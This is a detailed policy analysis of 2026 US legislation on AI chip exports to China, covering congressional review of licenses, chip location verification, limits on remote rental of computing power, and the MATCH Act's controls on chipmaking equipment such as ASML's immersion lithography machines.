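Taken literally, some of this is close to a ban. Any large shipment to China adds to the computing power installed there, which narrows the American lead unless the United States adds more. The promise about the buyer would be hard to make for China's biggest technology companies. Mast called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), and the Defense Department has put Tencent on its own list of such companies. But an administration that wanted the sale could read the words more generously, and the bill does not define "indirectly" or name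 anyone outside the executive branch to check its conclusion.

The act would first cancel existing licenses to send covered chips to countries of concern, including those issued under the January rule, and require BIS to reject new applications within one business day. This freeze would last until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration keen to sell could write it quickly. The strategy would have to assess the idea behind much of the case for selling, that China would slow its own chip production if it could buy American chips.

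### The faster route for exports to allies

In return for tighter limits on China, the bill would relax controls elsewhere. As in the House draft of GAIN, trusted US companies could send covered chips to their own data centers abroad without a license, except in Macau, Hong Kong and countries under an arms embargo. BIS would have 90 days to write the standards for trusted status. The standards would have to favor companies that buy chips from factories supporting American manufacturing.

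The provision for exports to allies is somewhat narrower than that name suggests, because the chips would have to remain under the American company's ownership and control. Amazon or Microsoft could equip a data center in Germany more easily, but a German company that wanted to own the chips would gain nothing at first. BIS would have to consider extending the program to certain allied countries, but would not have to extend it. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the sponsors presented the arrangement as an advantage because allies would get the computing power while the United States kept ownership and oversight of the chips.

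### An H200 license, day by day

Suppose that Mast's original House bill has become law, the freeze is over, and Nvidia wants to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company. It applies with the certifications that the January rule requires, and the departments take up to 90 days to review the application. BIS decides to approve it and notifies Congress on Monday, 1 March 2027. A resolution to stop the sale could then move as follows, if nearly everything went right for its supporters:

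- Day 0, 1 March: The two committees receive the application, the name of the buyer, the number of chips and the government's certifications.
- Day 1, 2 March: A senator introduces a joint resolution prohibiting the export.
- Day 11, 12 March: The Senate committee's ten days to report on the resolution run out.
- Day 14, 15 March: A supporter moves to take the resolution away from the committee. Debate on the motion lasts an hour at most, and opponents cannot filibuster it.
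- Day 15, 16 March: The Senate passes the resolution by a simple majority after no more than ten hours of debate.
- Day 16, 17 March: The House passes the same text.
- Day 17, 18 March: The resolution reaches the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.
- Day 29, 30 March: The president vetoes it on the last permitted day. Both chambers would have to override the veto by two-thirds votes before midnight.
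- Day 30, 31 March: BIS may issue the license.

Even on this schedule, a president who wanted the sale could delay until the time to block it had run out. Congress could still override the veto in April and make the resolution law, but some of the chips might already have shipped. The resolution could also stall in the House at day 16, because the special procedure there begins only after the Foreign Affairs Committee has sent the resolution to the floor. The committee's chair could therefore block it by taking no action.

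Under S. 4456, most of these steps would not occur. BIS could issue the license 30 days after notifying the committees. During that time, members could demand briefings and complain in public, but to block the sale they would have to pass an ordinary bill, which senators could filibuster.

### What happened when Congress reviewed arms sales

Mast borrowed this procedure from the Arms Export Control Act, which requires the president to notify Congress 30 days before completing a major arms sale, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and a few other allies. The notice requirement starts at $14 million for major defense equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), while the chip bill would apply to licenses of any size. The president can skip the waiting period for arms sales by declaring an emergency, but the chip bill has no such exception.

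Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, although the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024) counted 298 resolutions of disapproval since 1974. At first, the two chambers could block a sale without the president's signature. They came closest in 1981, when the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate rejected the resolution 48 to 52. Since 1986 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The one joint resolution that became law, in 1985, led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan but did not block it.

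This record gives strong reason to doubt that Congress would veto individual chip sales. Defenders of the arms procedure respond that it works earlier and less publicly. The State Department tells the committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and it generally waits if one of their leaders places a "hold" on the sale. The Congressional Research Service found that strong opposition in Congress has affected the timing and content of some sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others.

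However, no law requires the administration to respect a hold. In February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite a hold. Khawam doubts that the custom of respecting holds would carry over to chips, because the bill is meant to constrain an administration that opposes its purpose. That seems right, at least for the H200, because a president who has personally announced the sales and expects 25 percent of the proceeds is unlikely to drop a sale when a committee chair objects.

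*Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) proposes a remedy: an arms sale should go ahead only if Congress passes a resolution approving it, rather than going ahead when Congress does nothing. None of the chip bills would require such approval. For Blackwells, the sponsors avoided the problem by proposing to ban sales outright.

### Objections and replies

Under the bill, Nvidia and AMD would face 30 days of notice on top of a 90-day review. That makes four months, or five in the summer, and a Chinese customer might order from Huawei instead. The sponsors accept some delay for countries of concern and point to the exemption for trusted companies, which would speed up exports to everyone else. Mast also defended the notice, asking why Congress would not want to know "what the AI arms dealers want to sell to our adversaries". An extra month does not seem decisive for a product that buyers plan to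 use for years. The freeze and the cancellation of existing licenses would hurt sales more.

Congressional review could also make licensing more political. Two committees would learn the name of each buyer and the size of each order, and rival companies or foreign governments could lobby committee members over a single sale. Khawam sees a benefit in the attention, because journalists and voters would hear about decisions that officials might otherwise settle in private. Licensing was already political. The administration had reversed itself on the H20 within months in 2025 and treated the controls as a flexible tool of trade policy. The bill would only let Congress stop sales that the administration had already decided to allow, so some of the influencers were wrong to claim that it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, "greenlight" sales to China.

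David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, objected on behalf of the president. When a social media post described the bill as an attack on presidential authority, Sacks shared it with the comment "Correct." This constitutional argument is weak because the president's power over chip exports comes from Congress, which has taken back some power over exports before. In the defense bill for fiscal 1999, Congress reclassified commercial satellites as defense articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department because of concerns about technology reaching China.

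Sacks's comment fairly described what the bill would do. The sponsors, however, presented the bill as Trump's own policy. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, told the committee that it "implements the offensive plan" Trump had laid out, and the Senate sponsors said it would codify "President Trump's prohibition" on exporting the most capable chips. The 21,000 threshold matches the January rule, but the bill would prevent Trump from changing it for most of his remaining term.

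Sacks also still argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Chinese officials and executives have given little sign of accepting that dependence. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January that even with Nvidia's chips, "our determination to pursue independent innovation will remain unwavering". Wei had good reason to say so in public, but Beijing's reported demand that H200 buyers also purchase Chinese chips suggests that it meant to keep its own industry growing.

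Khawam supports congressional oversight but objects to the ban on restricted chips, because a law written for the threats of 2026 may stay in force through inertia after those threats change, while a review procedure can adapt. Khawam would put Blackwells through notice and review as well, with informal holds and no emergency exception. This would be more flexible than a ban, but it would depend on cooperation that Khawam doubts the administration would offer. Since none of 298 resolutions had blocked a sale, supporters of strict limits had good reason to prefer a ban.

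### Mast's amendment to the defense bill

In late June Mast turned to the defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 27 June, follows the Banks and Warren text almost word for word. Mast added an annual Defense Department report on how the Chinese military uses AI. He also restored the joint resolution for blocking a license, but without the special procedures that would have sped it through each chamber.

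| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Mast's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most powerful chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Joint resolution to block a license | Yes, with fast procedures | No | Yes, without fast procedures |
| When BIS could first change the thresholds | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy |

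Without those procedures, the resolution would give Congress almost no new power, because Congress can already pass a law against a particular sale whenever it has the votes. The amendment even adds a small restriction, since a resolution could disclose the buyer and the number and type of chips but nothing else from the license. This would protect some of the exporter's commercial secrets.

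## The Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act: smuggled and rented chips

A ban on selling Blackwells to China, like the one in the AI OVERWATCH Act, stops only sales that exporters ask permission to make. Chinese companies can also get the computing power by buying chips that a middleman has smuggled out of a third country, or by renting chips that stay in a data center in a country such as Malaysia. The Chip Security Act would deal with smuggling by making exporters check where their chips end up. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a license for renting.

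### What was known about smuggling

In a simple smuggling scheme, a company in Singapore or Malaysia orders servers for a data center it says it is building, then ships them to China. Export officials call this diversion. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) cites a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report describing an "underground network" that brought Nvidia chips into China, partly through sellers in Singapore.

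Prosecutors have since documented some smuggling networks in detail. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 chips and their successor, the H200. The smugglers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company and falsified the shipping papers. The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. On the day of the announcement, Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

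Court cases prove that smuggling happens but give little indication of its scale. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used press reports and other public evidence to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, but it deserves less weight than it usually gets because the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom. For comparison, at roughly $30,000 a chip, the Texas case involved a little over 5,000 chips.

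Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. After the guilty pleas, that claim no longer held. By November 2026 the US government also suspected Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), which argues that the bill would make existing controls more effective.

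As originally written, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips, and on computers containing them, before they were exported to any foreign country, including allies such as Canada. Commerce could choose any technique that was feasible at enactment.

License holders would also have to report promptly to BIS if they got credible information that a chip was not at the location listed in the license application, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of actual or attempted tampering. Faking a chip's location would count as tampering. Commerce could keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, and make license holders supply the information.

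The original bill had a more ambitious second stage. Within a year, Commerce would have to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what kind of work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If it found any of these appropriate, it would have to require them within another two years.

Later drafts were easier on the industry. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July, extended the deadline to one year. It also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one, so in-person inspections could meet the requirement without anything being built into the chip. In late June 2026 Huizenga offered a much longer version as an amendment to the defense bill, and the U.S. House of Representatives published it alongside Mast's.

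| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year, with a draft rule after 270 days |
| What counts as a check | Location verification by software, hardware or physical means | Signals to a known server, on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company, or anything else Commerce finds reliable |
| Reporting | License holders must report suspected diversion or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
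| Products | Chips and computers in the listed control categories | Only those designed or marketed for data centers |
| Changes to stolen chips | Commerce must study them | Not mentioned |
| Waiver | None | Possible, with 30 days' notice to Congress |

Under the amendment, the Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Microsoft could attest that it still controlled the chips in its German data center, while a little-known Malaysian company might have to accept electronic checks or inspections. Nobody would have to alter the hardware to verify a chip's location, and contract manufacturers such as TSMC would have no obligations for chips that other companies designed.

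Commerce would have a lot of room to decide how strict the requirement was. It would first send Congress a study of the available methods, and the rule would apply only "to the extent consistent with" the study's recommendations, so an administration that disliked the idea could recommend weak checks. Waiving the requirement altogether would be harder. Commerce would have to find that the checks put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security interests, and that its other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis.

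### How a chip can show where it is

The most discussed method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A check could work like this:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Another chip cannot produce the same signature without the key.
3. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer.
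4. Software turns that time into a maximum distance. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometers.
5. Landmarks elsewhere repeat the test. Each one draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Suppose that a landmark in Singapore gets an answer after 8 milliseconds. Over fiber, the chip can be no more than 800 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take about 20 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable. The chip is therefore not in China. (Radio signals through the air travel about half as fast again as light in fiber, but even then 8 milliseconds allows only 1,200 kilometers.)

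A fast answer proves that the chip is close, but a slow one proves very little because cable detours and busy networks add delay. An answer after 25 milliseconds might come from Hainan or from an overloaded data center in Kuala Lumpur. The method is still useful against smugglers, who can easily delay an answer but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows. A chip in Shenzhen could pass for one in Singapore only if someone had extracted its secret key and put it in a machine in Singapore, so the method depends on how well the chip protects that key.

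It also depends on having landmarks in the right places. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the chip's response arrived in little more than a millisecond. No landmark could detect a chip's move to the building next door.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia already offers a free tool for this, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025. Data-center operators use the software to monitor their graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. It estimates their location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says it monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, which is fewer than the middle estimate of how many chips smugglers took to China in 2024.

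On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia would also keep visiting customers after delivery to check whether the chips were still there. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had described a regional version of the policy, which required cloud providers to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

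The Chinese technology site 快科技 noted in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) that the November announcement gave no starting date and did not specify whether Nvidia's customers must install the software on older equipment. The site added that the tool is not a built-in GPS tracker or a remote off switch.

Nvidia's requirement is no substitute for the bill because it covers only one company's chips and one class of customer. A smuggler posing as a university would fall outside it, and Nvidia can drop it at any time. Nvidia would also be policing its own customers. Still, the company will find it hard to argue that location checks are impractical now that it plans to require them.

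### Back doors, privacy and chips that stay offline

Nvidia's main public objection was about security, and in August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could find and use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it.

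*The Chip Security Act*, a reply from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, called this a misconception. It said the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms" and quoted a clause about kill switches and geofencing (a lock that stops a chip from working outside an approved area).

Both sides overstated their case. Nvidia attacked kill switches, but location verification does not need one, because a chip can answer a timed message without having a way to be shut down. The clause that the Action Fund quoted is missing from the bill as introduced, which told Commerce to study ways of modifying stolen chips, so Nvidia had some reason to worry about where that study would lead. The clause does appear in the June 2026 amendment, but it says only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch. It does not forbid Commerce to require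 one under its other powers.

An ordinary location check could still introduce new weaknesses, because attackers can probe any software that answers outside messages. The sponsors recognized this risk and would have Commerce examine whether later mechanisms would create vulnerabilities or slow the chips down. The size of the risk depends on the check's design. The check would also add less risk at a data center that already reports on its chips through Fleet Intelligence than at one that keeps its network closed.

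On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had back doors. Because the Chip Security Act would cover exports to every foreign country, it would also apply to H200s that Nvidia sold to China legally, and would give Chinese officials another reason to tell companies to buy from Huawei. Nvidia would consider that a serious drawback, but it is unlikely to persuade the many supporters of the bill who would rather the sales did not happen at all.

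Privacy is a more awkward problem for friendly countries. A French hospital group may not want the US government to keep a register of which AI chips it uses and where. The original bill directed Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" in its second stage but did not apply that condition to the register. Under the 2026 amendment, Commerce would work out how the rules could apply in countries with strict data laws. Audits or attestations might satisfy a customer who refused electronic checks, but Commerce could still keep the register.

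The cost of the checks is hard to judge because neither version includes an estimate. Software checks should be cheap on chips that already have the necessary keys, but repeated visits to hundreds of sites would be expensive. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. He was more worried about delays from the new export rules.

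The easiest way to evade the check is to keep the chip offline. A chip without an outside connection cannot respond to a landmark, and companies can train AI models on a closed network. The check would then show only that the chip was missing, which is still useful if somebody has to follow up. Under the amendment, Commerce's rule could require a report whenever a check failed, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. An inspector could then ask the original buyer to produce the chip, and Nvidia could stop supplying a buyer who couldn't, although the chip itself would be gone. The requirement also would not cover chips that reached China before the rule took effect, because it applies to new exports and transfers.

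### Why renting was not exporting

Even a perfect location check would miss a rented chip, because the chip is where its owner said it would be. An engineer in Shanghai can train a model over the internet on a B200 in Malaysia, sending data to the chip and downloading the finished model.

Export law developed to control the movement of products abroad, from one foreign country to another, or between parties within a country. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server without downloading it. These interpretations were reasonable when few people considered rented computing a strategic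 resource.

As a result, the rules treated owning and renting chips differently. If a Chinese company wanted to put 1,000 B200s in its own data center in Malaysia, the seller needed a license, because the rules depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained that this requirement still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. But if a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented all of them to the Chinese company, the rental itself needed no license. During the House debate, Huizenga argued for closing this gap, saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

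In November 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity abroad because they feared Washington was about to restrict access to it.

One argument for the old arrangement is that the owner of a rented chip can cut off a customer, which Nvidia cannot do after a sale, and that the rent goes to companies outside China. These advantages matter only if the owner knows who the customer is and is willing to lose the business. Cutting off a customer also has no effect on a model the customer has already trained and downloaded.

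### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote the Remote Access Security Act to add "remote access" to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers. The House-passed text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network, from a location other than the item's, if Commerce determines that the use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then require licenses and impose penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

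Under the bill, Chinese companies could keep renting chips as before unless Commerce wrote a rule restricting rentals. Commerce would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees informed of planned rules, including their effect on the economy, but would not need the committees' approval.

The power would be broader than some supporters suggested. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor from Washington state, told the House that the bill was about users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and gave examples such as training AI to help build weapons of mass destruction. The text that passed is not limited to those countries or uses. It covers any "foreign person", so Commerce could in principle require a license for a Brazilian bank if it made the finding of serious risk. The definition also includes access through negligence, although the bill says this would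 not make criminal convictions easier.

### BIS acts under its existing powers

BIS partly worked around the gap before Congress passed the bill. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

The rule controls the shipment of the chips instead of treating the rental as an export. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that later starts serving such customers also needs a license. Data centers already serving them had 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and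 social media companies.

The limit is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Crossing it would take 758 H200s or 334 B200s. Data centers that share work as a single system count together toward the limit. A Chinese company might therefore still rent smaller clusters from several unconnected operators, though these would be less useful for training one large model.

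BIS also added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. This part of the rule targets smuggling more than renting, and it is what worried Rudometkin.

Renting remained easier than buying in that BIS said it would review license applications for the data centers case by case, while requests to sell Blackwells to China face a presumption of denial.

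Lawler's bill would still add to the rule. BIS can withdraw its own rule, and its power under the rule depends on chips being exported or transferred abroad. The bill would let BIS regulate the rental itself, including a Chinese company's use of chips that stay in Virginia. Morrison Foerster also called some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", and a clear statute would leave operators less to dispute. Nvidia asked Congress on 30 November to pass a law authorizing the new remote access rules.

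### Two popular bills waiting for the Senate

Both bills had enough votes in the House. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Remote Access Security Act 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* recorded. POPVOX's *H.R. 8152 Remote Access Security Act* shows that the version Lawler introduced in 2024 also reached that committee, and he had to start again in April 2025.

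The Chip Security Act moved more slowly. The House committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, but as of April 2026 the full House had not voted on it. In mid-November, ten months after the House sent the Remote Access Security Act to the Senate, lawmakers were still pressing their colleagues to pass both bills.

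## The MATCH Act: chipmaking equipment and pressure on allies

Chinese companies that cannot buy, smuggle or rent Nvidia's chips can still use Chinese ones, if factories in China can make enough of them. Those factories depend heavily on foreign machines. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would stop the sale and repair of the machines that China cannot replace. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips," Brian Mast said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

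Restricting chips alone would be only partly effective, because Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia turn to Huawei. The MATCH Act therefore covers the machines used to make chips. Many of these come from the Netherlands and Japan, where Congress has no direct say, so the bill would give allied governments a deadline to match American restrictions. If they missed it, the United States would claim authority over their companies' machines and restrict them itself.

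### Who makes the machines, and who repairs them

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can produce finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML dominates that market too, as Sterling reported for Reuters when the bill appeared, although Nikon of Japan also makes immersion machines. Other equipment etches material away, deposits new layers and inspects the result. The main suppliers of this equipment are Tokyo Electron and three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

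China can still buy much of this equipment. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine there and needs a license for its more advanced immersion models, but its immersion exports are only partly curbed, according to van Gerven (2026) in *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*. Japan has controlled exports of 23 categories of equipment since July 2023, according to the research firm TrendForce. The American rules focus on equipment for advanced chips and on particular Chinese companies and factories, so tools for older chips continue to sell.

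Immersion machines can make quite advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses them on its 7-nanometer production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. China has no proven substitute for them. It produces about 1 percent of the lithography machines it needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

A sales ban would not affect the machines already in Chinese factories, and those machines need constant servicing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes ASML and Tokyo Electron staff who work full-time at customers' factories, calibrating machines and swapping parts. US rules bar the three American companies from doing this work at China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. CSIS gives the allies more credit,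 noting that the Dutch and Japanese governments have taken "often discreet" steps to restrict what their toolmakers supply and service. Any such steps have evidently not gone as far as the American ban.

### The bill as introduced

Michael Baumgartner introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026 with ten cosponsors, five from each party. They included Rich McCormick, one of the two Republicans who had voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act in committee. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 4281, on 13 April with Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, so Tim Scott's approval mattered for this bill too.

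The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would restrict a list of chipmaking tools throughout China and the other countries of concern. The list includes all immersion DUV machines, regardless of precision, equipment for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures, and every tool that already needs a license for the whole country. Officials would add other tools with American content if no country of concern made comparable ones in high volume. Selling or servicing a listed tool would require a license, and the policy would be to refuse it. Existing factories owned by companies from outside those countries would be exempt, which should protect the Chinese plants of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix.

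The bill would also cut off certain factories from nearly all equipment with American content, listed or not. This restriction would cover Chinese-owned factories in China that make advanced chips, and any factory tied to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. A factory would count as tied to Huawei if its owner has a joint venture or research agreement with Huawei, even if the factory is outside China. A European chipmaker with a Huawei research project could therefore be covered, though the sponsors probably did not intend that.

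Allied governments would have 150 days from enactment to adopt equivalent controls. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the allies were taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the defense and energy secretaries agreed. After the deadline, BIS and the State Department would have to impose US controls on equipment from any country that had not complied. They could lift those controls once the country adopted its own.

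The United States already claims authority over some goods made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law can apply to a foreign item made directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on them. It can also apply to a foreign product with more than a minimum share of controlled American content. The MATCH Act would reduce that minimum to zero. It would also cover products containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, which would include nearly every modern chipmaking machine.

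ChinaTalk considers the House and Senate bills identical in substance, but their texts differ in ways that would matter to ASML.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| When the US imposes controls on an ally's equipment | When officials cannot certify that all allied suppliers have complied | When officials certify that diplomacy with that country has failed and that delay would harm national security |
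| When a Chinese equivalent can keep a tool off the list | China or another country of concern makes comparable tools "in high volume" | They make enough comparable tools to meet 75 percent of their own demand |
| Servicing that the US would control at covered factories | All servicing of equipment with American content | Servicing of such equipment that is also under the ally's jurisdiction |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

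The first difference is probably the largest. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch could say that talks were still under way and never certify that they had failed. It would miss a legal deadline, but US controls on Dutch machines would not take effect automatically. The House version makes this harder, although its five-year limit makes it less permanent than most of its supporters and critics suggest.

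On 16 April the sponsors circulated a draft that dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools and softened the rule on servicing, according to Tom's Hardware. Dropping the ban was a fairly small concession, because BIS already restricted those tools for advanced factories. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to wtfvote.us' *MATCH Act*.

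### A worn-out laser in Shanghai

Suppose that the House bill, exactly as introduced, became law on 1 January 2027. SMIC has an ASML immersion machine in a Shanghai factory, bought legally years earlier, and in June its laser wears out. Before the act, ASML could have sent an engineer with a new one. Now the calendar looks like this:

- 2 March, day 60: US officials give Congress their list of covered tools and factories.
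- 1 April, day 90: They brief Congress on the talks with allies.
- 31 May, day 150: The Dutch government has not adopted matching controls, and nobody has granted an extension. US regulations take effect.
- 10 June: The laser fails.

Under the MATCH Act, ASML would need an American license to repair a Dutch machine at an SMIC factory in China, and the policy would be to refuse it. The machine meets the bill's definition because it contains American parts, and the factory is covered because it belongs to SMIC, whatever chips it makes. ASML would also need a license to guide SMIC's staff through the repair by video, because the bill counts remote diagnosis, software updates, training and even sharing good maintenance practice as servicing.

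The replacement laser is a separate problem because it is itself an export. ChinaTalk found it unclear whether specialist suppliers such as Japan's Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers after ASML had to leave. The House text seems clearer. It would prohibit companies from noncompliant allied countries from exporting any item with American content to a covered factory, which would almost certainly include a modern laser. However, officials might not pursue every shipment, and ChinaTalk expected them to enforce no more than the minimum.

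If the Dutch government had matched the American rules by 31 May, it would block the repair itself. An extension would let ASML continue repairs until 29 August at the latest. ASML could keep repairing the same machine if it were in an existing Samsung factory in China with no ties to the listed companies.

ASML could in theory defy the rule, but according to ChinaTalk it would then risk fines, the seizure of assets and the loss of American technology. The last threat is serious because ASML's laser subsidiary, Cymer, is in California.

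### What the companies stand to lose

China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking tools in 2024, or 39 percent of the main suppliers' revenue, according to House China committee figures in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools* (2026). CSIS puts China's share of ASML's 2025 revenue at 27 percent. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a POLITICO figure of nearly a third, which may count only machine sales.

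*Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that ASML expected China's share of its sales to fall to around 20 percent in 2026. Losing some Chinese orders would hurt ASML less than before, because demand from the AI boom had pushed its third-quarter sales to a record €11.7 billion. Still, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. At the third quarter's pace, a fifth of a year's sales would be a little over €9 billion, so that estimate assumes ASML would lose most of its Chinese business.

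Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that restrictions would only make Chinese competitors build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, but CSIS makes the same argument.

The American toolmakers have mixed interests in the bill. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA earned a combined $19 billion in China in 2025, even though direct shipments from the United States to China fell by 34 percent, Tom's Hardware reported. They would benefit if ASML and Tokyo Electron had to obey the same servicing rules, but the bill would also write restrictions on their own sales into law. Lam benefited from the change in the April draft because it is one of the two companies that dominate cryogenic etching.

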